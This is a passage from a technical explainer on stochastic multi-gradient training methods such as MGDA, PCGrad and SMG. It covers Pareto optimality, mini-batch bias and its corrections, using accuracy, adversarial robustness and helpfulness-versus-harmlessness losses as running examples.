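# Stochastic multi-gradient methods for training on competing objectives such as accuracy, robustness and safety

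## What does it mean to train on losses that conflict?

Multi-objective training fits one model to several goals at the same time. A developer may want an image classifier that is accurate on ordinary photographs and also hard to fool with doctored ones, or a chatbot that gives useful answers but declines to help with a poisoning. Each goal is expressed as a loss, a number that is low when the model does well, and the aim of training is to lower all the losses. Often, past some point, lowering one loss raises another. Stochastic multi-gradient methods are training algorithms for this situation. They compute a separate slope for each loss from small random samples of the data, then combine the slopes into a single step meant to lower every loss at once.

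### One loss, then several

A model's parameters, written together as θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. A large network has billions of them. A loss f(θ) averages the model's errors over a set of training examples. Its gradient, ∇f(θ), lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter and points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction by replacing θ with θ − α∇f(θ), where the step size α is a small positive number, and repeats this until the loss stops falling.

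An exact gradient requires a pass over every training example, which is too slow for large datasets. Practitioners instead estimate it from a mini-batch, a small random sample redrawn at each step. The estimate is correct on average, but any particular draw has some error. Liu and Vicente (2021) point out in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* that only the expected step is sure to go downhill, so the method is sensitive to how much the estimates vary. Larger batches reduce this variation but require more computation.

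Training on m goals gives a vector of losses, f(θ) = (f₁(θ), …, fₘ(θ)), and each entry is an objective with its own gradient. A step against ∇f₁ with a small step size α changes f₂ by roughly −α times the inner product of the two gradients (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results). If the inner product is negative, the gradients conflict and the step raises f₂. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and its gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 2), whose inner product is −1. A step of size 0.1 against the first gradient lowers f₁ by about 0.1 and raises f₂ by the same amount, but a small step along (−1, −1) lowers both. Progress on both losses can therefore still be possible when two gradients conflict, even though a small step against either gradient alone raises the other loss.

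### How robustness and safety become losses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned resistance to such inputs into a loss by measuring the error after the worst alteration an attacker may make:

robust loss(θ) = average over examples (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

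Here x is an image, y its correct label, L the ordinary loss and S the set of allowed alterations. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, no pixel value could move by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so they approximated it by taking seven small steps in the pixels that increase the loss. They then took one ordinary training step in θ on the altered image. Danskin's theorem justifies this training step for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst alteration is also a gradient of the robust loss. Neural networks do not quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the robust loss still fell steadily in the experiments. An optimiser can therefore treat robustness as another loss with a usable gradient.

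The network that Mądry and colleagues used reaches 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered that to 87.3%, and the adversarially trained network scored 45.8% under their hardest direct attack.

Part of that trade-off may be unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification task in which high accuracy provably rules out high robustness. One feature of the input agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature slightly barely affects the strong feature but reverses the weak features' correlation with the label. Any classifier that is at least 99% accurate must rely on the weak features, and its accuracy under attack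 is then at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. More data does not help, because the conflict is in the data distribution itself.

Researchers dispute whether photographs resemble this construction. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) cites work suggesting that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent, but methods so far have not eliminated it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 published robust classifiers with conventionally trained models of the same or a related architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because no figure for the exact one exists; with exact matches only, the range is 4.0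 to 14.0 points. These figures cover only models trained so far, so they cannot establish what is possible in principle.

A second kind of robust loss changes the mixture of inputs rather than the inputs themselves. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided the training data into groups and minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst. One of their tasks was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in a dataset where most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network trained on the average loss was 97.3% accurate overall and 60.0% accurate on its worst group. Training on the worst-group loss, with a strong penalty on large parameters, lowered overall accuracy to 96.6% but raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%.

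Two goals can conflict in use even when the losses that represent them do not conflict in training. Without the penalty, the network could fit practically every training picture, so the average loss and the worst-group loss both fell to almost zero and no longer conflicted. The failure showed up only on new pictures. On a dataset of celebrity faces, training on either loss gave the same 41.1% accuracy on the worst group at test time.

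Yang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *From Dual Tracking to Clipping*, extend the idea to several objectives by giving each its own imagined adversary. The adversary picks the data distribution that maximizes that objective's loss minus a penalty, which grows as the distribution moves away from the real data. The result is a vector of robust losses, one per objective.

Safety in language models needs a different construction, because there is no correct label to compare an answer with. Developers collect comparisons: a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer has a hidden reward and that the probability of preferring the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function that turns any number into a probability. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train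 on such comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, reads a reward off the language model itself:

reward of answer y to prompt x = β · log [ πθ(y | x) / πref(y | x) ]

The numerator is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, the denominator is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β is a constant. Let z be the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the loss as the average of −log σ(z) over the comparisons. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older method, which uses a separate reward model.) At the start of training the model equals its reference, so z is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.13 at z = 2 and 2.13 at z = −2.

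This formula gives a harmlessness loss if the raters are told to choose the less harmful answer, and a helpfulness loss if they are told to choose the more useful one. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as separate objectives of this sort. Suppose a prompt asks how to open a neighbour's lock, and the helpfulness raters prefer the instructions while the harmlessness raters prefer the refusal. On that pair, one loss falls only when z rises and the other only when z falls, so no change to the model lowers both. How badly the two losses conflict over a whole dataset depends on how many prompts are like this one and on whether the model can distinguish them from the rest.

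### Better, worse and neither

With one loss, the model with the lower loss is better, but with several losses, many pairs of models have no overall better model. In the standard terminology, which Chen and colleagues set out, model A dominates model B if A is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. For example, a model with losses of (0.2, 0.5) dominates one with losses of (0.3, 0.5). Some papers, including Liu and Vicente's, use "dominates" only when A is strictly better on every objective.

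*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) gives an example of two classifiers where neither dominates. The inputs are points on a line, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes, each as wide as the distance an attacker may move a point. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can push every point over a boundary, so its clean and attacked error rates are (0, 1). A classifier that labels every point positive is useless for telling the classes apart, but it is more robust because attacks can't change its output, and its error rates are (½, ½).

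A Pareto-optimal point is a model that no other model dominates. The Pareto front is the set of loss values that the Pareto-optimal points reach, so it shows the available trade-offs. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ and two losses, f₁ = θ² and f₂ = (θ − 1)², which are minimized at θ = 0 and θ = 1 respectively. The point θ = 1, with losses (1, 0), dominates θ = 2, with losses (4, 1). Between 0 and 1, any change in θ that lowers one loss raises the other, so every θ in that range is Pareto-optimal. The front is a curve from (0, 1) through (0.25, 0.25) to (1, 0).

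The same definitions work for robust losses. Yang and colleagues replace each objective's ordinary loss with its worst-case loss, and they warn that a model that is Pareto-optimal on the original data may stop being so when the data for each objective shift.

Checking Pareto optimality directly would require comparing a model with every other model. Gradients give only local information, so they can only be used to check a local version of the condition, called Pareto stationarity. A point is Pareto stationary if no direction lowers all the objectives to first order, or equivalently, if some weighted average of their gradients is zero, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In the one-parameter example, the gradients at θ = 0.25 are 0.5 and −1.5, and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 cancel them. At θ = 2 the gradients are 4 and 2. Both are positive, so no weighted average of them is zero, and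 a small step to the left lowers both losses.

Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary when the losses are smooth and the parameters are free to move in any direction, but the reverse is not always true. For example, two losses might both have a shallow dip at one θ and a much deeper dip at another. Both gradients are zero in the shallow dip, so it is Pareto-stationary, but the deeper dip dominates it. Stationarity does guarantee optimality if all the objectives are convex (bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms) and the weights that cancel the gradients are all positive, but neural network losses are not convex.

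### The weighted sum and the model it cannot find

The simplest way to train on several objectives is to minimise a weighted sum of them, which is called linear scalarization. The developer fixes a positive weight for each objective and runs ordinary gradient descent on w₁f₁ + … + wₘfₘ. Any model that minimises the sum is Pareto-optimal, since a model that dominated it would have a smaller sum. TRADES, the robust training method of Zhang and colleagues, uses a sum with one term for accuracy and another that penalises predictions for changing under attack, and a constant sets the balance between them. In the striped example, that constant determines whether training yields the classifier that follows the stripes or the one that always answers "positive".

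Liu and Vicente name several drawbacks of weighting the objectives. Weights are hard to choose in advance, particularly when the objectives have different magnitudes. Evenly spaced weights often give models that bunch together on the front. And if some objectives are not convex, parts of the front may be unreachable with any weights.

Three models are enough to show how that last failure comes about. Suppose a developer can train only these three, with a helpfulness loss and a harmlessness loss each on a scale from 0 to 1:

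| Model | Losses | Score, weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Score, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score, weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Model B is Pareto-optimal because A is worse on harmlessness and C is worse on helpfulness. But no weighted sum of the two losses selects B. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, A scores 1 − w and C scores w, so one of them always scores 0.5 or less, while B always scores 0.6. A developer who tries a hundred weights will see only A, which helps with anything, and C, which helps with nothing. If the developer instead ranks the models by the worse of their two losses, B wins with 0.6 against 1 for each of the others.

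In the one-parameter example, the weighted sum can reach every point on the front. That front has the same two endpoints, but its middle curves towards the origin, and weights w and 1 − w give θ = 1 − w. Chen and colleagues state the general rule that the weighted sum finds the convex part of a front, and finds only the endpoints if the whole front bulges outward.

Missing B may matter little when losses simply add up over users, because a developer could serve A to half the users and C to the other half. The average would be (0.5, 0.5), which is better than B on both counts. This is much harder to accept for safety, because half of the users would be talking to a model with no restraint at all. Whether the fronts of real networks bulge enough for this to matter is an empirical question, and a well-tuned weighted sum remains the baseline that every other method has to beat.

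### What a multi-objective algorithm has to settle

Anyone proposing an alternative to the weighted sum has to answer three questions: which direction each step should take when the gradients disagree and mini-batch noise makes them all imprecise, where the run stops, and who chose that stopping point. For the direction, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients, and most methods in this field derive from it. For the stopping point, a proof may guarantee only Pareto stationarity, which is a weaker condition than Pareto optimality.

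With a weighted sum, the answer to the last question is at least formally clear, because the developer set the weights. Chen and colleagues note that the owner of a customer-service chatbot may care most about harmlessness, while the owner of an educational tool may put reasoning and factual accuracy first. An algorithm that recomputes its own weights at every step doesn't account for such priorities unless someone builds them in. Liu and Vicente acknowledge that they don't know in advance which point on the front their own method will reach.

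## How does a multi-gradient step lower every loss at once?

Unless a model is Pareto-stationary, at least one direction, and usually many, will lower all of its losses to first order. These are called common descent directions. MGDA picks the one that makes the smallest improvement among the losses as large as possible. Mini-batch noise breaks part of the reasoning behind this rule, so we assume for now that every gradient is exact.

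### Helping the loss that gains least

Write g₁, …, gₘ for the gradients of the m objectives at the current parameters, and d for a proposed change to those parameters. A small move along d changes objective i at the rate gᵢ · d, the inner product of the two vectors, and a negative rate is an improvement. The largest of the m rates belongs to the loss that gains least. Minimising that rate alone has no solution, because doubling d doubles every rate and the best step would be infinitely long. The problem that Liu and Vicente take from Fliege and Svaiter's work of 2000 therefore adds a charge for length:

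choose d to minimise [ max over i of gᵢ · d ] + ½‖d‖²

Here ‖d‖² is the sum of the squared entries of d. With a single objective, the solution is d = −g₁, which is ordinary gradient descent. With several objectives, d = 0 scores 0, so any direction with a score below 0 must lower every loss.

This is the primal problem, and it has as many unknowns as the model has parameters. A second problem, its dual, has only m unknowns. To get there, give each gradient a weight λᵢ that is zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, and write g_λ for the weighted average λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ. The largest of several numbers is never smaller than a weighted average of them, so the score of any direction d is at least

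g_λ · d + ½‖d‖² = ½‖d + g_λ‖² − ½‖g_λ‖² ≥ −½‖g_λ‖²

This holds for every choice of weights, and the tightest limit comes from the weights that make g_λ shortest. Call that shortest average p. No direction can score below −½‖p‖². The dual problem is to find p:

choose weights λ₁, …, λₘ to minimise ‖λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ‖²

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the gradients. If two gradients are drawn as arrows from the origin, their convex hull is the line segment between the arrowheads, and p is the point on that segment nearest to the origin.

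### Why the step works

MGDA steps along −p. Each gradient gᵢ lies in the convex hull, and so does every point p + t(gᵢ − p) on the line from p to gᵢ, where t runs from 0 to 1. None of these points is shorter than p, so

‖p‖² + 2t p · (gᵢ − p) + t²‖gᵢ − p‖² ≥ ‖p‖²

Subtracting ‖p‖² from both sides, dividing by t and letting t shrink towards zero gives p · (gᵢ − p) ≥ 0, or p · gᵢ ≥ ‖p‖². Moving along −p therefore lowers every objective at a rate of at least ‖p‖². In *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, Chen (2026) derives the same inequality in one line from the fact that p is the projection of the origin onto the hull.

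The inequality also shows that the two problems have the same answer. The direction −p scores at most −‖p‖² + ½‖p‖² = −½‖p‖², and no direction can score lower. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) reaches this conclusion with Lagrange multipliers. The primal problem is convex, so its best score equals the dual's.

Every objective with a positive weight falls at exactly the rate ‖p‖², and only an objective with zero weight can fall faster. This is because the weighted average of the numbers p · gᵢ is p · p, or ‖p‖², and none of those numbers is below ‖p‖².

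The vector p is zero exactly at Pareto-stationary points. If p is not zero, −p lowers every loss, so the point is not stationary. If p is zero, the weighted average of the rates gᵢ · d is zero for any direction d, so the rates cannot all be negative and no direction lowers every loss. This makes ‖p‖² a stationarity measure, and Liu and Vicente suggest the length of the step as a natural stopping test.

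### An example with two gradients

Suppose a model has two parameters, a task gradient g₁ = (4, 0) and a safety gradient g₂ = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −4, so they conflict. For two objectives, Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the weights in closed form:

λ₁ = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², and λ₂ = 1 − λ₁

If the formula gives a λ₁ below 0 or above 1, the nearer of those two limits replaces it. Here the numerator is (−5, 1) · (−1, 1) = 6 and the denominator is 26, so the weights are 3/13 on the task and 10/13 on safety. The shortest vector is

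p = 3/13 × (4, 0) + 10/13 × (−1, 1) = (2/13, 10/13)

Its inner product with each gradient is 8/13, which is also its squared length. Both losses fall at the rate 8/13, or about 0.62.

A weighted sum with equal weights would instead step against the average gradient, (1.5, 0.5). The task loss then falls at the rate 6, but the safety loss rises at the rate 1. In the primal problem, this direction scores 1 + ½ × 2.5 = 2.25, which is worse than the score of 0 for taking no step. MGDA's direction scores −4/13. It keeps the safety loss from rising, but the task loss falls much more slowly.

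The limits on λ₁ matter when the gradients point in roughly the same direction. If the safety gradient were (1, 1), the formula would give −0.2, so λ₁ would be set to 0 and MGDA would use only the safety gradient. The safety loss would fall at a rate of 2 and the task loss at a rate of 4, even though the task gradient has zero weight.

The equal rates in the main example depend on the units of the losses. If the developer multiplied the task loss by 10, its gradient would be (40, 0) and the weights would move to about 0.025 and 0.975. MGDA would step against (0.024, 0.975). The safety loss would then fall at a rate of about 0.95, and the task loss, in its original units, at 0.095. The step would mainly reduce the safety loss, even though the goals haven't changed, because the shortest average gives more weight to the shorter gradient.

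### From a direction to an algorithm

The proof concerns rates of change at a single point, but a real step has some length. Suppose no objective's gradient changes by more than L times the distance moved. A step of size α along −p then lowers every objective by at least α(1 − Lα/2)‖p‖². With α = 1/L, this guaranteed decrease is ‖p‖²/(2L). Liu and Vicente describe two ways to choose the step size in practice. One is to fix it in inverse proportion to the largest L among the objectives, and the other is to start with a long step and shorten it until the losses fall enough.

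Starting from θ = 2, the algorithm finishes in one step on the one-parameter losses f₁ = θ² and f₂ = (θ − 1)². The gradients there are 4 and 2, so their shortest weighted average is 2, with all the weight on f₂. Both losses have L = 2, so a step of size 1/L = ½ moves θ to 1 and lowers the losses from (4, 1) to (1, 0). At θ = 1 the gradient of f₂ is zero, so the shortest average is also zero and the algorithm stops.

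Stopping there does no harm, since θ = 1 is Pareto-optimal. But MGDA stops whenever any one gradient is zero, even if the other losses could still fall without any loss rising. Quinton and Rey give an example with two parameters, x and y, and the losses x² and y². Setting x = y = 0 minimises both. At x = 0 and y = 3 the first gradient is zero, so MGDA stops, although lowering y to 0 would cut the second loss from 9 to 0 without changing the first. Both losses are convex, so the problem can occur even without the complicated losses of neural networks.

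Gradients that are merely small cause a milder form of the same problem. Quinton and Rey trained small image classifiers on sets of 1,024 pictures, in batches of 32, and treated each picture's loss as a separate objective. They tuned the learning rate for every method. MGDA did comparatively badly at lowering the average training loss. They attribute this to its sensitivity to small gradients, because the whole step shrinks once the network has learned one picture in the batch.

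### Origins, and the move to neural networks

The condition for stationarity goes back to Kuhn and Tucker's 1951 work on constrained optimisation. Chen credits the shortest-vector direction to Mukai in 1980, Fliege and Svaiter in 2000 and Désidéri in 2012, while Liu and Vicente credit the method to Fliege and Svaiter. Fliege and Svaiter started from the primal problem, whereas Désidéri, who gave the algorithm its present name, started from the shortest vector. According to Quinton and Rey, the two formulations were independent.

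Sener and Koltun adapted MGDA to deep learning in 2018. Networks that do several tasks often have a shared body and a separate output section for each task. The tasks conflict only over the shared parameters, so Sener and Koltun apply MGDA to those and use ordinary gradient descent for the rest.

Finding the shortest weighted average of more than two gradients required a new method. Computational geometry already had algorithms for this problem, but they are designed for many points in two or three dimensions, whereas training a network involves a few gradients in millions of dimensions. For any given weights, the squared length of the average depends only on the inner products gᵢ · gⱼ. Ten objectives give a 10-by-10 table of these products, however large the network is. A standard solver for quadratic programs (minimizing a quadratic function under linear constraints) can then find the weights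 from this table.

Sener and Koltun use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeats three operations:

1. Compute the current weighted average of the gradients, beginning with equal weights.
2. Find the gradient with the smallest inner product with that average. It belongs to the loss that the current direction serves worst.
3. Shift weight towards that gradient, using the two-vector formula to decide how much.

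The process ends when the shift is close to zero. In the example, equal weights give the average (1.5, 0.5), whose inner products with the task and safety gradients are 6 and −1, so safety is worse served. The shortest vector on the line segment from (1.5, 0.5) to (−1, 1) lies 7/13 of the way along, which leaves 6/13 × ½ = 3/13 of the weight on the task. One round finds the exact answer here, but problems with more gradients usually take several. Sener and Koltun report that the solver adds little to training time; computing a separate gradient for every objective adds more.

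### Removing the conflict instead

MGDA isn't the only way to combine conflicting gradients. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". It leaves two gradients alone if their inner product is zero or positive. If the inner product is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

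replace gᵢ with gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

The result is perpendicular to gⱼ, so a step against it doesn't change objective j to first order. PCGrad then adds the altered gradients. In the example, the task gradient becomes (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2), and the safety gradient becomes (−1, 1) + ¼ × (4, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum is (2, 3), and a step against it lowers both losses.

The three methods produce vectors of very different lengths, so the last two columns of this table divide each rate by the length of the vector. A negative number means the loss rises.

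| Method | Vector to step against | Fall in task loss | Fall in safety loss | Task, per unit length | Safety, per unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | (1.5, 0.5) | 6 | −1 | 3.79 | −0.63 |
| MGDA | (2/13, 10/13) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | 8 | 1 | 2.22 | 0.28 |

Neither MGDA nor PCGrad raises the safety loss, but MGDA lowers both losses at the same rate, while PCGrad lowers the one with the longer gradient faster. When two gradients conflict at an angle φ, PCGrad lowers objective i at the rate ‖gᵢ‖² sin²φ. A step against gᵢ alone would lower it at the rate ‖gᵢ‖², so PCGrad achieves the same fraction, sin²φ, of each objective's best rate. Here the angle is 135 degrees and the fraction is one half, so the task loss falls at a rate of 8 instead of 16, and the safety loss at a rate of 1 instead of 2.

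A step against the average gradient lowers the average loss if the step is short enough, whether or not the gradients conflict. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict causes trouble when the gradients also have very unequal lengths and the losses are sharply curved. The longer gradient then dominates the step. Because of the curvature, a step of practical size lowers the dominant loss less than the slope predicts and raises the other loss more. They prove that, for two objectives, one PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than one ordinary step when all three conditions are strong enough and the step is long enough.

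The main PCGrad experiments support the idea that direction matters. On a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one, while a single policy trained in the ordinary way learned fewer than half. Keeping only PCGrad's change of direction made it do worse, and keeping only its change of length made it do much worse. But these tasks need not oppose one another, since a capable enough policy could do them all, so the results are weaker evidence about goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, where some conflict may be unavoidable.

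Direct comparisons between PCGrad and MGDA are inconclusive. On a dataset of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, Yu and colleagues report an average error of 8.69% for PCGrad and 8.95% for Sener and Koltun's MGDA-based method, which they reran from the published code. But Sener and Koltun had reported 8.25%, which would put their method ahead. The two results for their method differ by 0.70 percentage points, which is more than either differs from PCGrad's result.

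PCGrad's protection also breaks down with more than two losses. It projects against the other gradients one at a time, in random order, and a later projection can restore a conflict that an earlier one removed. Quinton and Rey demonstrate this with the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −1). Depending on the order, PCGrad steps against one of four vectors, and each step raises at least one loss. No method could lower all three losses in this example, because it is Pareto-stationary, but PCGrad can fail even when such a step exists. If each gradient has a third entry of 0.1, a step against (0, 0, 1) lowers all three losses, yet a step against any vector PCGrad can produce still raises one of them. MGDA's inequality, by contrast, holds for any number of objectives.

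*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) makes the related objection that a PCGrad step, unlike an MGDA step, doesn't solve any clearly stated problem, which makes PCGrad hard to analyse in general. The paper's method, CAGrad, like MGDA, tries to help the loss that improves least, but it only searches for steps near the average gradient.

Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad, applied to two convex losses, either reaches the minimum of their sum or stops early at a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed and the projections reduce both to zero. The proof assumes that the gradient of the summed loss doesn't change too abruptly and that the steps are short enough. Training on an equally weighted sum of the losses would reach the same minimum. They expect early stops to be rare in practice, because gradients from random mini-batches are almost never exactly opposed.

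## Why does mini-batch noise bias the step, and how is the bias corrected?

MGDA's guarantee assumes exact gradients. With mini-batch gradients, the step can be biased, meaning wrong on average, even when each gradient used to compute it is right on average. Ordinary noise largely cancels over many steps, but a bias keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

### MGDA on mini-batches

The stochastic multi-gradient method (SMG) of Liu and Vicente is MGDA with estimated gradients in place of the exact ones. A hat marks anything that depends on the mini-batch. Each iteration has three parts:

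1. Draw a mini-batch and compute a gradient ĝᵢ for every objective.
2. Find the weights λ̂₁, …, λ̂ₘ of their shortest weighted average, as in MGDA.
3. Replace θ with θ − α(λ̂₁ĝ₁ + … + λ̂ₘĝₘ).

Chen credits the first analysis of this algorithm to Mercier and colleagues in 2018. Liu and Vicente say the earlier work missed the bias and so needed unnatural assumptions.

SMG has no good stopping test. Exact MGDA can stop when its step is close to zero, but a sampled step can be zero at a point that is not Pareto-stationary because noise can make two gradients look opposed. Liu and Vicente suggest setting a maximum number of iterations.

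### Why the errors do not cancel

Take the one-parameter losses f₁ = θ² and f₂ = (θ − 1)² again, with the model at θ = 1. The gradients are 2 and 0, so exact MGDA stops. Now suppose that each mini-batch gives the first gradient exactly but adds either +1 or −1 to the second, with equal probability. Both estimates are right on average, but the SMG step isn't:

| Gradients | Weights | Shortest average |
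|---|---|---|
| Sampled: 2 and +1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Sampled: 2 and −1 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 0 |
| Mean over the two samples | 1/6 and 5/6 | 0.5 |
| Exact: 2 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |

When the error is +1, the gradients appear to agree and the step lowers θ. When the error is −1, they appear to conflict and θ does not change. No sample raises θ, so the average step lowers it by 0.5α and moves the model away from the second loss's minimum.

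The underlying cause is that SMG computes the weights from the same noisy gradients that they multiply. The mean of the weighted average splits into two parts:

mean step vector = Σ (mean of λ̂ᵢ) gᵢ + Σ covariance of λ̂ᵢ and ĝᵢ

The first sum differs from MGDA's vector if the weights are wrong on average. Here the first gradient gets a mean weight of 1/6 instead of 0, which contributes 1/6 × 2 = 1/3. The covariance measures how much a weight and its gradient vary together. The second gradient gets a weight of 1 when it is +1 but only 2/3 when it is −1, which contributes ½ × (1 − 2/3) = 1/6. The two contributions add up to 0.5.

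The drift continues until the model reaches θ = ½. Between ½ and 1 the mean step vector is θ − ½, and below ½ the sampled gradients never have the same sign, so the model stops moving. SMG therefore ends with losses of (0.25, 0.25), whereas exact MGDA would stay at (1, 0). Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, but if f₂ were a safety loss, noise alone would have raised it from 0 to 0.25. With errors of ±0.5 the drift would end at θ = 0.75, so batch size affects which trade-off the run reaches by changing the amount of noise.

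A fixed weighted sum doesn't have this bias. With equal weights, the two samples give 1.5 and 0.5, which average to the exact value of 1. PCGrad is biased because it alters gradients only when the sampled ones conflict. In the example, its combined gradient is 3 for one sample and 0 for the other, which average 1.5, while the exact gradients give 2.

In models with more parameters, the bias can do worse than shift the trade-off, because it can keep a method from reaching a Pareto-optimal point at all. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Multi-Objective Gradient Manipulation and Beyond* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) warns that this may happen to methods such as MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad when they run on mini-batches. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows it on a small problem with two losses. With zero-mean Gaussian noise added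 to the gradients, SMG, PCGrad and CAGrad each finished at dominated points from some of the five starting points tested. MGDA with exact gradients reached the Pareto front from all five.

Liu and Vicente also measured the bias directly. They generated 3,000 four-dimensional gradients for each of two objectives, drew 10,000 batches at each batch size and averaged the errors. The bias fell as the batches grew and vanished once a batch contained the whole dataset. The noise was small, with a typical error of only 2% to 3% of the gradient's length, so the experiment confirms that the bias exists but provides little evidence of how large it is when training a neural network.

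### How far can a small error move the step?

To control the bias, Liu and Vicente assumed that the weights are Lipschitz continuous in the gradients, which means that the change in the weights is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the gradients.

Chen notes, citing a proof by Zhou and colleagues, that this assumption fails in general. For example, if two one-dimensional gradients are 1 and 1.001, the shortest weighted average puts all the weight on the first. Swapping the two values changes each gradient by only 0.001 but moves all the weight to the second. The same happens however small the gap is, so no fixed multiple of the change in the gradients can bound the change in the weights.

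In that example the step itself did not change, since the shortest average is 1 both times. The direction is generally more stable than the weights, but it isn't Lipschitz either. It is ½-Hölder continuous, meaning that its change is at most a constant times the *square root* of the change in the gradients:

‖p − p′‖ ≤ C · ‖G − G′‖^½

G and G′ are two sets of gradients, written as matrices with one column per objective, and p and p′ are their shortest weighted averages. According to *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (Huang and Chen, 2026), the distance between p and p′ is at most C times the square root of the distance between G and G′, and no exponent above ½ works in general. The constant C is 2√B if B is an upper bound on the overall size of the gradients. Because the square root of a small number is much larger than the number itself,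 a small error in the gradients can cause a much larger error in their shortest weighted average.

This example shows why the square root is needed. The gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have the shortest average (1, 0). Changing the second gradient to (0.99, 0.1), a move of 0.01, changes the shortest average to about (0.990, 0.099), a move of about 0.1, which is ten times as far. With gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), changing the second to (0.9999, 0.01) moves the shortest average a hundred times as far as the gradient.

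Both cases involve nearly identical gradients. Huang and Chen prove that the direction is Lipschitz when the gradients are well separated. For two objectives, they measure the separation by ρ = ½‖g₁ − g₂‖². If ρ is at least μ for both sets of gradients, the direction moves at most 1 + 2B²/μ times as far as the gradients do. For the earlier task and safety gradients, (4, 0) and (−1, 1), ρ is 13 and the bound is about 3.8. For (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), ρ is 0.005 and the bound is about 800. The step is therefore most sensitive where the two objectives almost agree. A badly chosen direction does the least harm there, since either step in the example above lowers both losses.

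The step's length is much less sensitive to changes in the gradients. Chen proves that it changes by no more than the gradients do. For any fixed weights, a small change in the gradients changes the length of their weighted average by at most that amount, so the shortest length can't change by more either. The proof avoids the square root and establishes a faster convergence rate for SMG than earlier analyses did.

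### Growing the batches

SMG reduces the bias by increasing the batch size during training. Liu and Vicente require the average error in each gradient to shrink at least as fast as the step size α. The error of a batch of b examples falls like 1/√b, so b has to grow like 1/α². The batch must therefore grow in proportion to k if the step size after k steps is proportional to 1/√k, and in proportion to k² if the step size is proportional to 1/k, which they use for strongly convex losses (losses whose curvature has a positive minimum everywhere).

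In the running example, averaging 100 samples reduces the bias at θ = 1 from 0.5 to about 0.04. But if the batch starts at one example and grows by one each step, 1,000 steps process 500,500 examples, compared with 32,000 for a constant batch of 32. After 10,000 steps, the totals are about 50 million and 320,000. Fernando and colleagues add that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, larger batches require more trials before each update, which may be infeasible.

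The square root makes increasing the batch size less effective. Quadrupling the batch size halves the typical gradient error. This also halves the bound on the direction's error where the direction is Lipschitz continuous, but where it is only ½-Hölder continuous, halving the bound takes a batch 16 times as large.

### Averaging the weights

Zhou and colleagues proposed a correction that works with constant batches, called CR-MOGM (correlation-reduced multi-objective gradient manipulation). It computes the weights λ̂ from each batch as SMG does, but blends them with the weights from earlier steps:

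λ̄ ← a λ̄ + (1 − a) λ̂

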